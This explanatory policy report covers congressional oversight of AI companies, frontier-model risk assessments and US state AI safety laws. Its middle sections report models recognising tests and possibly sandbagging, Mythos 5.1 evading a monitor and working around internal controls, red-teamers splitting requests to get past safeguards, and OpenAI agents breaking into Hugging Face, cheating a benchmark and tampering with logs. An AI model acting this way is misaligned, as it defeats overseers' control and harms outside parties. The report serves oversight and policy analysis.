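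The public may still learn less from a compulsory demand than from a letter. The FTC keeps most of what companies send it confidential, though it can publish a summary. A congressional committee could ask the FTC for the answers that the public can't see. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have held that laws against public disclosure don't entitle agencies or companies to withhold documents from Congress.

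| Instrument | Who issues it | Must the company answer? | Penalty | Does the answer become public? | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's letter | Any member of Congress | No | None for silence | If the company or the member publishes it | Only through pressure |
| Committee request | Usually the chair | No, but a subpoena may follow | None for silence; up to five years in prison for lying | If the company or the committee publishes it | Only through pressure |
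| Invitation to a hearing | A committee or subcommittee | No | None for declining; up to five years for lying | Yes, unless the session is closed | Only through pressure |
| Subpoena | A committee, often through its chair | Yes, unless it has a valid legal objection | Up to a year in jail and a fine; a court can also order compliance | If the committee releases it | No |
| FTC order or demand | The FTC | Yes, unless the FTC or a court narrows or cancels it | A court can order compliance; daily fines for late 6(b) reports | Usually not, apart from summaries | No; that takes a separate case |
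| State investigative demand | A state attorney general | Yes, unless a court narrows or cancels it | Varies by state; a court can order compliance | Usually not, unless a lawsuit follows | No; that takes a separate case |

All six tools are weakest in the last column. They are for gathering information, so a company can answer every question fully, admit to serious risks and still release its model the next day. To stop the release, an agency would normally have to persuade a court that it breaks an existing law, or get the company to agree to wait. Private groups can also go to court. The day before Hawley's hearing, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the breach. Liu reported that the group wants a judge to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If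 the group wins, the order would limit what the agents may do, but OpenAI could still release new models.

### Are letters only publicity?

There is a good case that lawmakers' letters compel little. Lawmakers often publish them at once, with a press release, and lose nothing if the company ignores them. Meta seems never to have replied formally in 2023, and OpenAI faced no penalty for answering House members a week late. The threat of legislation behind the letters also looked weak in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

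The other view is that letters work indirectly, through a company's reputation, the written record and the threat of legislation. The evidence that they work through reputation is thin. OpenAI answered the five senators' letter in nine days in 2024, but the press was already covering its employees' complaints, and the testing agreement OpenAI mentioned was already under negotiation. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, welcomed the senators' letter but said it was "not enough" without legislation.

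The written record has the clearest effect, because it helps legislators ask better questions. Without OpenAI's reply to the five senators, Warren and Trahan might not have known to ask about the company's Deployment Safety Board. This makes it hard to defend the view that letters and hearings produce only publicity. But better questions do not by themselves make releases safer, and no developer seems to have said publicly that it postponed a model because of a letter.

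Timing is part of the reason. In 1984, political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for problems itself, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it relies on others to report them. Most of the letters about AI responded to alarms from employees, journalists or researchers, often after the model was already in use or had already done damage. At best, a letter sent then can improve the next assessment.

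To decide between the two views, researchers could compare companies that received a letter with similar ones that did not. In December 2025, senators wrote to eight companies asking for complete system cards on the day of release. If those companies began publishing their cards more promptly and other developers didn't, that would count against the publicity view, though the senators may have picked companies that were already under pressure to improve. Internal emails would be stronger evidence, particularly if they showed managers changing a test or a launch date after a letter arrived. Such emails might become available through a lawsuit or a subpoena.

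The change of power in Congress offers another test. Democrats take control in January 2027, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas, at least for Nvidia. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is already preparing hearings on AI, after government investigators got the four most-used AI platforms to draw up plans for a terrorist attack (CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works*). Under the committee's current rules, the chair can issue subpoenas without the other party's consent. Some of the lawmakers who could only ask for information in 2026 will chair committees. If AI companies start giving these lawmakers fuller answers before any subpoena arrives, that would show that the threat behind a letter matters, whereas answers as vague as before would make the publicity view look stronger.

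## What does a risk assessment contain, and how much can it show?

In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how it judged risks before a public release. A full answer can now be as long as a book. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1, has more than 200 pages. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos, which blocks fewer requests.

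In a complete risk assessment, the developer identifies a harm and how it could happen, sets a threshold, tests whether the model has the dangerous ability, tests the safeguards, judges the remaining risk, decides on release, and says what would make it reassess. In its card, Anthropic covers some version of each step and admits many of the weak points.

### Naming the harm and the path to it

An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes a harm and the chain of events that would lead to it. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, CB-1, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, uses an AI model to make a known weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-funded team developing a new weapon uses an AI model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

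Two more threat models concern the model's own actions. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could misuse a position of trust inside a company or government. A model could also speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI enough to upset the balance of power. For hacking, Anthropic separates a model that helps people with known techniques (Tier 1) from one that runs whole operations alone and invents new techniques (Tier 2).

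Testers use the path to decide what to test. Making a weapon involves many difficult steps, and a model that helps only with the easy ones adds little risk. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to long, multi-step tasks than to single answers.

Testers can easily miss a harm that nobody has named. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, even though several methods exist.

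### Setting a threshold

A threshold is the point at which a developer's rules require something extra, such as stronger safeguards. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. This test is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check the result because the company removed many of the measurements from its public reports.

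These thresholds describe what a model can do, not how much risk is acceptable. A limit on acceptable risk needs a probability and a severity, for example a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Every company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Companies tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

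Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. These scores are not a reliable measure of safety, because the researchers scored written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice, and many of the scores required subjective judgment. They also used a standard that one of them had helped to write, based on industries with decades of experience. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a typical company could close much of the gap to a full score by making commitments that others have already made.

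Companies also change their thresholds. In August 2026 Anthropic revised its thresholds for AI research and for new weapons, and listed both changes in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models. A revision can correct a badly set threshold or loosen one that a model would otherwise cross, and outsiders can hardly tell which has happened unless the company gives its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear justification.

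### Testing for the capability

Before testing a model for dangerous abilities, developers often remove its refusals, because a model that declines to answer looks less capable than it is. Anthropic ran many of its weapons tests on an earlier, "helpful-only" copy of Mythos 5.1. It still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects it had some weaknesses that are milder in the final model. The company says this modestly lowers its confidence in the results.

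On four of the five automated biology tests, the model passed at least one mark that Anthropic had set in advance as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. On a test of predicting and designing the behavior of genetic sequences, it did better than most of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test since 2018. Anthropic plans to drop the fifth test, on getting around the screening of DNA orders, because the scoring can reward designs that would not work and reject ones that might.

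Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, relying mostly on specialists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of them rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. Reviewers complained that the model rarely had new ideas, presented guesses as figures and made overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them.

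Another exercise gives some evidence against the claim that the model can't substitute for scarce expertise. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best team without such an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. With only five teams, this could be luck, and a defensive plan on paper is much easier to produce than a working weapon.

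MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic already treats the model as able to help with known weapons, so the assessment depends on the harder question about experts. As far as the reviewers know, the newest automated test for that question is from May 2026.

Good tests quickly become too easy for new models. In one hacking test, models had to turn known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 98%. The next model can hardly improve on 98%, so the test will no longer show whether it is more dangerous. Anthropic has already stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human scores. It now relies more on its staff's experience of working with the model, which is relevant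 evidence but hard for outsiders to reproduce.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic before release. It had access for 10 business days, ran three tasks and studied 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model did worse than experts on tasks that needed judgment. For Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, METR (2026) again had access for 10 business days and ran five tasks. It did not check whether the model had crossed Anthropic's thresholds or was misaligned, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

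All these tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If Heron, Larkfield's imaginary model, fails to complete a difficult attack, it may still be capable of it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

### Does the help work in a laboratory?

Most automated tests measure the model alone, but the danger often depends on what a person can do with it. Researchers can study this in an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The institute listed no such trial for the other six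 companies it examined.

Hong and colleagues ran a larger trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

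This is some of the best evidence that a model's high score on biology questions does not necessarily mean it can make a novice competent in the laboratory. But only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A standard calculation gives a range for the true difference that extends to about six percentage points in the AI group's favor, which would nearly double the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

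The models in the trial were also more than a year old by the time Mythos 5.1 came out. A careful laboratory trial takes months to organize, run and analyze, and developers now release new models faster than that. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether current models help novices, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's assumption that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 abilities.

### Testing the safeguards

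Anthropic assumed that Fable 5.1 could help with known weapons and with hacking, so much of its case for releasing the model depends on safeguards. For hacking, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious exchanges. A separate AI model then helps determine which ones to block. On most of Anthropic's services, a weaker model answers the blocked requests.

Several outside companies tried to get around this system. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no single trick that worked on every task. In 10 sessions they got useful pieces by making requests that each looked harmless, and in four of those sessions they produced a working attack with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced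 comparable results on their own. If so, the added risk is small, but the testers' success also shows why checking one request at a time is not enough.

Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to pose 100 questions seeking harmful information and 100 seeking information that could be used for good or harm. It got useful answers to none of the first group and two of the second.

Stronger safeguards can also block more legitimate requests. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer legitimate requests from cybersecurity defenders than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic made its safeguards more cautious than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. A test of safeguards should therefore count the harmless requests they block as well as the harmful ones they let through.

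### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose Larkfield attacks Heron's safeguards 300 times and every attack fails. This doesn't prove that the safeguards always work. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that all 300 would fail.

Statisticians work backwards from a clean record to an upper bound on the failure rate. They find the rate p at which 300 trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, by solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05. The answer is just under 1%, and dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same result. Larkfield can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, which still allows about 100 failures in 10,000 attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, Larkfield would need about 30,000 trials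 without a failure.

By the same shortcut, Gray Swan's 100 failed attempts to get harmful information give an upper bound of about 3%. Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests do not give a bound of 3 in 6,500, because many were steps in the same few attacks. Ten rewordings of one idea are also closer to one trial than to ten.

Even the 1% bound is optimistic, because the calculation treats the test attacks and future attacks as random samples from the same population. Real attackers look for weak spots, learn from each refusal, combine several models and can keep trying for months. Once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the failure rate for that method may then be close to 100%. The bound is still useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard on the same test, but it is a much weaker forecast of what criminals will manage after release.

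### Models that recognize a test

Taking more samples does not help if the model behaves differently during tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed as a result.

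A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or it might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model is doing either. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. But in its August risk report, Anthropic said one limitation of its case on misalignment is that models might recognize tests more often than it believes.

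Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at finishing a hidden side task without detection. In one set of tests, it got past an AI monitor in 22% of attempts with its written reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it turned on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded in 15% of attempts against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that, because the monitor had also improved, the new model was not significantly better at undermining its oversight than the older one had been at release. That seems reasonable, but it means the model's safety depends on the monitor continuing to keep up.

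### Judging what risk is left

Someone has to combine all this evidence into a judgment. Anthropic rates the remaining risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons as low but "still not negligible," and says it is somewhat uncertain about its conclusion on new weapons. It gives no probability for either, and readers who accept every test result in the card could still disagree about whether a "low" risk is acceptable.

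Low percentages in a risk assessment can mislead. Through monitoring, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls inside the company, apparently to finish the user's task. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, which could still mean nearly 100 cases per million, and the figure includes only the cases that the monitoring caught. How much these cases matter depends on what the model had access to each time.

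Rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment depends heavily on judgment. In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because companies had disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its own arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It is sensible to consider surprising incidents elsewhere when the models are similar and the methods are new, but there is no formula for how much weight to give them.

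### Deciding on release, and when to reassess

Release is rarely a yes-or-no decision. Anthropic offered the same weights at two levels of access and gave both versions stricter biology safeguards than its weaker models have, although it had judged both to be below CB-2. It kept the two access levels for the next version in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The August risk report also covered two models that the company had no plans to release publicly.

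Outsiders often can't tell from a company's framework how such a decision would go. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving an internal audit team, which could check whether the company followed its own procedure. There is a separate dispute about whether someone outside the company should test the model or have a veto.

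An assessment also goes out of date, and one model's assessment can't simply be copied to the next. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of July 15, and the September card describes what Mythos 5.1 changed. Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards the company uses in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

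The same model can also become riskier when customers connect it to new tools or attackers find a new way around its safeguards. Larkfield could commit in writing to reassess Heron after a successful attack on the safeguards, a serious incident, a large increase in the model's access, or a fixed number of months. Lawmakers could then check whether any of these had happened and how Larkfield responded.

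### A breach during a test

This procedure works only if the tests are safe to run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them on ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic used the same benchmark for Mythos 5.1.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of METR and Redwood's three investigators, reports that between July 7 and July 13 about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they worked out a way to cheat on ExploitGym as a whole. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

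Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. If so, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the forum version of the report, also describes an agent that recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part, which would have reassured a tester who watched only that agent.

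A check at public release would have come too late, so OpenAI would have needed an earlier, smaller assessment of the test itself. Such an assessment is difficult because testers can't know whether a test environment will contain a model without some idea of how good the model is at hacking, which is what the test is meant to measure. They can partly address this problem by testing earlier, weaker versions first, adding tools and network access gradually, and assuming that the model may be more capable than expected.

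Other companies have had this problem too. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low in severity. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what drove the behavior.

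The breach also casts doubt on test scores. An agent that cheats can get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and its cheating reveals a more worrying tendency that the score leaves out. Testers need to read samples of what the agents did before they rely on the scores.

### Which of the lawmakers' questions can testing answer?

Many questions in the letters to AI companies are factual, and a company could answer them with tests or its own records. Others are about what risks the company is willing to take.

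| Question | What could answer it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model help with fraud or hacking? (Two senators to Meta, 2023) | Tests with and without safeguards | Requests and tricks nobody tried |
| How large must a problem be before monitoring is highly likely to catch it? (Five senators to OpenAI, 2024) | Planting known problems and counting how many the monitoring finds | Problems nobody thought to plant |
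| How often did models exceed their limits inside the company? (House members to OpenAI, 2026) | Logs and incident records | Cases the monitoring missed |
| When should a model stay private? (Two senators to Meta, 2023) | A judgment about acceptable risk | Whether a given model has reached that point |
| Why release a model that is harder to monitor? (Blumenthal to OpenAI, 2026) | A judgment that weighs benefits against risks | How much harm the monitoring would miss |
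| How likely is a leak, and what would follow? (Two senators to Meta, 2023) | Security tests and past leaks, in part | The probability and size of a rare disaster |

Tests can inform the judgments in the table, but people have to make them. If Heron gives unskilled attackers a 10% better chance of success, no further experiment will show whether that is acceptable. That depends on how much good the model does, who would suffer from the attacks and who gets to decide. Each company can set its own limit, or legislators can set one for everyone.

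Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability that a new frontier model will contribute to a catastrophe, because such events are rare or have never happened and the models keep changing. It is also not yet possible to show conclusively that a model lacks an ability, or that it would behave the same way if it could detect that it wasn't being tested. If a company gives a precise figure on one of these points without explaining how it got there, lawmakers should be more suspicious.

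Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems of frontier AI risk management into three kinds by cause: scientists don't agree on a method, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or companies fail to do things that specialists already agree on. Lawmakers can do most about the third kind. They could ask Larkfield which version of Heron it tested, how many independent attacks it tried, how long the testers had, what limit it set beforehand and which questions it couldn't answer. Larkfield could supply all of that without any scientific breakthrough.

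## What do US state laws require before a release?

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, follow that document, and publish a summary of their risk assessment no later than the day they release a new model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with these requirements, which take effect in 2027. None of the three laws requires a state official to approve a model before its release.

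California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's is SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires outside audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer could hardly afford to avoid those states.

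### Which developers and which harms

The laws apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but switched to revenue in a 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

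A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The company must report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to write a safety framework or publish a risk assessment, so a well-funded startup with few customers could release a very capable model without explaining how it tested the model.

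New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
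- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exception makes marginal risk part of the definition.

The single-incident rule leaves out harms that add up slowly. If a chatbot encourages many children to harm themselves, or helps thousands of small-time fraudsters, each case is a separate incident far below the threshold. These laws therefore don't cover most of what worried the senators who wrote to Meta in 2023 and to eight companies in December 2025.

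### Releasing a model under SB 53

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, earned $600 million last year and trained Heron with enough computation to come under SB 53. It must first have a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the document has to cover. Larkfield must explain how it:

- uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
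- sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and assesses whether a model has reached them;
- applies protections based on those assessments;
- reviews the assessments and protections when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
- uses outsiders to assess the risks and the protections;
- updates the framework, and decides when a changed model needs a new report;
- protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering;
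- identifies and responds to serious incidents;
- makes sure that its staff follow these procedures;
- manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Larkfield has to publish the framework, review it at least once a year, and explain any important change publicly within 30 days.

SB 53 requires Larkfield to assess Heron indirectly, by making the company describe a method of assessment and then follow it. The law does not prescribe a single test or set a maximum score for Heron. This leaves the company a lot of freedom, but it also spares legislators from rewriting the law whenever a test becomes too easy for new models.

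The second document is the transparency report. Larkfield must publish one before or when it makes Heron, or a substantially modified version of it, available to customers. Besides the basic facts, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

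Larkfield has to disclose how much outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to use any unless its framework promised that it would. It can black out details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes what kind of information is missing and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

No official has to read any of this before Heron goes on sale. Larkfield could publish the report and open the service at the same time. Even if the report described a high remaining risk, the release would be legal unless Larkfield's own framework ruled it out. Afterwards, the attorney general can sue over a missing report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of Larkfield's annual revenue.

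After the release, Larkfield has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. This gives the state one way to learn that a published assessment is false.

### What New York and Illinois add

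As of early December 2026, only California's law was in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to pass. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The table uses New York's amended text (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and Illinois's enacted text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

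| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Report on a new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
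| Deadline if lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| State approval of the model | No | No | No |

Registration most resembles a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file, and can be fined $1,000 for each day without one. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about what a model can do. Neither state's act lets officials refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

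New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, including rules that require developers to report more. Its law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California and Illinois require a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject. A New York court or regulator could use the "in detail" wording to reject a vague framework, though it is too early to know whether any will.

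In all three states, the authorities keep incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments confidential but publish an annual report of combined, anonymous information. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws shortly before New York acted. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and no court seems to have blocked any of the three laws. Congress could still override them.

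### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to get an outside audit every year. The largest fines would have risen with the cost of the computation used to train the model.

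Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous.

This is a reasonable objection to a threshold based on computation, but it applies almost equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which uses the same 10^26 operations. SB 53 differs from the earlier bill mainly in requiring less. It has no ban on unreasonably risky releases and no shutdown requirement, and its fines are fixed and comparatively small. New York's legislators similarly dropped their own ban on high-risk releases. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million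 and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that section in September, shortly before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that they had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Early drafts of the RAISE Act also called for audits, but the final version does not require them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

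Illinois was the first state to keep the requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

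This audit covers compliance, so a company could pass it with a dangerous model. If Larkfield's framework calls for two weeks of testing and Larkfield tested Heron for two weeks, the auditor can confirm that but has no duty to decide whether two weeks were enough. The audit is also annual and not tied to any release, so Larkfield could release several models between audits. It would still help outsiders tell whether a company followed what it published, which they can rarely do and which the other two states' laws don't solve.

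California has since moved partway back toward SB 1047. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that, Xinhua reported. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that California was building its own auditing system before national and international standards had been settled. The laws regulate who may carry out an audit, so they are of limited use for frontier models as long as SB 53, as passed, does not require audits. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, which revived parts of SB 1047, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new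 AI safety plans*.

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not seem to have brought a public case under SB 53 in its first 11 months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". House members later asked about the model in their letter on the Hugging Face breach.

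The dispute is about how to read OpenAI's framework. If the company is right that the safeguards were required only for a model that could work independently for long periods, there was no violation. A court could settle this, but only the attorney general can sue under SB 53.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a larger gap because, according to Politico, it fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Two of the four kinds of incident, theft of or tampering with weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is hurt. A third requires catastrophic harm. The fourth comes closest because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs. But the deception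 must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition covers a hacking test that got out of hand.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would leave out many other ways a company can lose control of a model, such as an attack on the company's own systems.

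### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta opened an investigation of the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds at its head, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance is an old doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. SB 53 is not one of the named grounds, and the suit does not depend on it. It could still support the case, because lawyers often use the "unlawful" part of the Unfair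 Competition Law to bring in breaches of other statutes.

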